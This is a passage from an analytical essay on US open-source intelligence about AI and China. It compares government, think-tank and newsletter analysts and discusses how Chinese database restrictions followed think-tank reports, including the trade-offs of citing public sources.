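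They gave three main reasons. First, American laboratories no longer dominate research. The United States paid for more than two-thirds of the world's research and development in 1960 and less than a third by the time of the memo, so it has more to learn from others. Second, the intelligence agencies prefer secret collection and concentrate on military technology. Third, the agencies work under Title 50 of the US Code, which Chhabra and colleagues say inhibits them from sharing information with outsiders and from producing "net assessments", which compare foreign capabilities with American ones. Answering the adviser's question requires this kind of comparison.

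They also said China had more than 60,000 people collecting and analysing open-source information about foreign science and technology. That would be at least 20 times the staff of Usher's proposed agency. Another study from CSET gives a figure of about 100,000, but this includes field operatives as well as collectors and analysts.

Neither number is directly comparable with the size of an American agency's staff. The Chinese word *qingbao* covers both "intelligence" and "information", so some of these people may do jobs, such as librarian or patent researcher, that Americans wouldn't count as intelligence work. The Chinese system also helps to transfer foreign technology to Chinese organisations, which takes people that a purely analytical centre wouldn't need. The figures show that China takes this work seriously, but not how many analysts the United States needs.

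The CIA roundtable did not debate a centre outside the intelligence community, but several of the objections to Usher's agency would also apply to one, including the cost, the overlap with existing units and the time needed to set it up. A civilian centre would also have more trouble finding out what the agencies already knew. It could spend a year estimating Huawei's stock of memory chips when a classified report already contained the answer.

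CAISI already publishes comparisons of Chinese and American models, and it gives some idea of how such a centre might work for AI. It can work quickly, as it did on Kimi K3, but its officials have also been asked to report informally to the White House. Moving analysts out of the intelligence agencies therefore frees them to make comparisons but does not protect them from politicians. A fixed term for the centre's director and a requirement to publish its methods would help protect them.

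### Think tanks and newsletters as analysts

Much of the public evidence about AI comes from outside government. Four kinds of organisation show how differently such work can be paid for.

- CSET was founded at Georgetown University in 2019 by Jason Matheny, after he left IARPA, with $55 million from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Its researchers translate Chinese documents and analyse papers, patents and purchasing records in bulk.
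- RAND began in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces. It still gets most of its money from government contracts, and some of its staff have clearances and do classified work. Matheny became its president in 2022.
- Epoch AI, which Jaime Sevilla and other researchers started in 2022, builds public datasets on models, chips and data centres. Open Philanthropy has been its largest funder.
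- Newsletters depend more on their readers. Jordan Schneider's ChinaTalk combines free articles with ones for paying subscribers, while Dylan Patel's SemiAnalysis sells detailed research on chips to investors and technology companies.

Governments use their work, though it is often hard to prove that a report changed a decision. The International AI Safety Report, which about 30 governments backed, draws on Epoch's data on computing power. Politico reported in 2023 that RAND had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. CSET's influence has come partly through staff who moved into government. Matheny and Tarun Chhabra, who helped write the proposal for a civilian centre, both left for jobs in the Biden White House. Officials who have built a dataset at a think tank already know what it leaves out.

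These organisations can hire a chip engineer without waiting for a security clearance, compare Anthropic with DeepSeek freely, and publish in days. But they have weaknesses that an official should allow for.

A funder can influence which questions an organisation studies without changing the answers. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, considers advanced AI a serious danger, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Epoch AI faced criticism in January 2025 because OpenAI had paid for its FrontierMath test and could see most of the questions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the questions had not known this, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. SemiAnalysis has customers in the industry it covers. RAND's main customer is the government, so it has less reason to embarrass officials.

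Most independent analysts have no duty to answer an official's question. For example, an official looking for a hidden 10-megawatt data centre can't order Epoch AI to search for it. A government can buy an answer from RAND or SemiAnalysis, if they are willing to sell one. Ashdown (2022) adds in *Public Open Source Analysis and Intelligence* that public analysts are less accountable than government ones. An intelligence agency answers to inspectors and congressional committees, while a newsletter may only lose subscribers after a bad mistake.

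Outsiders also don't hear when secret evidence contradicts them. Suppose a classified report shows that Epoch's estimate of Huawei's production is twice the true number. An official who told Epoch would be disclosing classified information, and even a hint to "look again" would reveal some of it. The wrong number could then circulate for years, and ministers in other countries might rely on it.

Finally, independent analysts are less independent of one another than one would assume from their number. The overlap between ChinaTalk's and Epoch's chip estimates is one example. CSET, Epoch and some of RAND's AI research have had the same funder, and Matheny has led both CSET and RAND. If they all agree that computing power is the best measure of AI progress, it could be because the evidence supports that view or because they learned it from each other.

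For AI, a civilian centre could sensibly do the routine comparison of foreign and domestic models, with a smaller cleared unit kept to warn the centre's staff when they are about to make a mistake. A few of the centre's staff would need clearances to receive these warnings. Outside analysts would still be useful as competitors who can find errors in the centre's work.

### What publication gains and costs

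Outsiders can find those errors only if analysts publish their methods. ChinaTalk did, so readers could challenge its estimates of China's computing power, but nobody could check Kessler's figure for Huawei's output in the same way.

But the people being studied can read the same reports. In spring 2023 foreign researchers began to lose access to several Chinese databases:

- CNKI, which holds more than 90 per cent of China's scholarly publications according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023), suspended some of its services to foreign subscribers from 1 April.
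- Qichacha, a company database, began to demand a Chinese phone number. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) notes that a commission advising the US Congress had cited it in reports, whose claims were now hard to check.
- The financial data company Wind closed its register of companies to overseas users, though more than ten of them told Bloomberg (2023) that they could still use its other data.

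The Wall Street Journal reported that American think tanks had helped cause this. According to Bloomberg's summary, people who had consulted Chinese authorities said that the internet regulator told data providers in March to restrict foreign access to sensitive records. Reports from CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had alarmed officials. One was CSET's *Silicon Twist*, a June 2022 study of the Chinese military's access to American-designed AI chips, based on thousands of purchasing records.

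Many other outlets repeated the story, and CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) accepted that its work had reportedly provoked Beijing. All of these accounts come from the Journal's unnamed sources. A CSET spokeswoman said the organisation had no insight into what had prompted the restrictions.

*China's Thickening Information Fog* (Victor, 2024) lists company registrations, patents, purchasing documents, academic journals and statistical yearbooks among the restricted material. Think tanks had used several of these, which supports the Journal's account. *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China* (Brussee and von Carnap, 2024) reports a precedent in Xinjiang, where local governments stopped releasing census data from 2019 because it could serve as evidence of human rights violations.

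The Chinese regulator gave a different reason for the restrictions on CNKI. According to Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*, the regulator cited personal information and sensitive research in the database, and said that CNKI had to undergo a security review. That review opened in June 2022, the same month CSET published *Silicon Twist*, so the study is unlikely to have prompted the review. The study could still have affected the decision to cut off foreigners nine months later.

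China was also becoming more secretive about subjects unrelated to think tanks. Brussee and von Carnap found that the share of the Chinese cabinet's policy documents released to the public fell from 88 per cent in 2015 to 68 per cent in 2022. Courts published 63 per cent fewer judgments in 2022 than in 2020, which reduced access for Chinese and foreign readers alike. Documents can also disappear for reasons other than censorship. Of the links to policy documents that Brussee and von Carnap checked, 22 per cent no longer worked after two years, mostly because a website had changed or gone offline. Only 2 per cent of all the links checked were to documents missing from a site that otherwise still worked.

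The think tanks' reports therefore probably influenced which records China closed to foreigners and when. There is much weaker evidence that China would have left those records open if the think tanks had not published the reports.

Some of the damage was temporary. California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024) records that the University of California regained access to its suspended databases in March and April 2024, though Victor says some journals related to national security remained closed. CSET and Reuters have also kept using Chinese military purchasing records. However, China introduced new rules on online military information in February 2025, and *China’s ‘Reverse Firewall’* (Li, 2026) reported that several government websites had recently become unreachable from many places abroad.

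### Protecting a public source

An analyst who finds a valuable public record has to decide whether to cite it. If the chance that it closes is the same every year, then:

expected years of access = 1 / yearly chance of closure

Suppose a database has a 5 per cent chance of closing each year if analysts use it quietly and a 20 per cent chance if they cite it in public. They can expect 20 years of access in the first case and five in the second. Citing it is worthwhile only if a year of public use is worth more than four times as much as a year of quiet use. This could easily be true if the citation supports a finding that changes an export rule, but probably isn't if it is a footnote in a report that few people read.

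The numbers are invented, but they show why analysts in different organisations may choose differently. A think tank gets the credit for a striking report but shares the loss with every other user if the database closes. If another think tank will cite the database anyway, staying quiet won't keep it open. An intelligence agency gains less from publicity and has more reason to protect the source.

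Victor suggests that American agencies should protect some public sources much as they protect secret ones, and should consider obscuring them when they publish. He adds that few China scholars want to change the rules for citing sources in their own papers. Readers can't check a report without sources, just as they can't check the unnamed official's claim about DeepSeek's chips. Analysts can reduce this problem by saving copies of their sources before they publish and letting a few outside reviewers see them. Messingschlager (2026), writing about European research on China, proposes that scholars also state which records they could not reach, so that readers don't assume an inaccessible database was empty.

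Closed records can also push public analysts towards methods closer to spying. A researcher in Washington could ask a friend in Shanghai for a phone number to log in to Qichacha, a Chinese company database. The record might be one that anybody could read in 2022, but China widened its definition of espionage in 2023, and its police could detain the friend but not the researcher in Washington.
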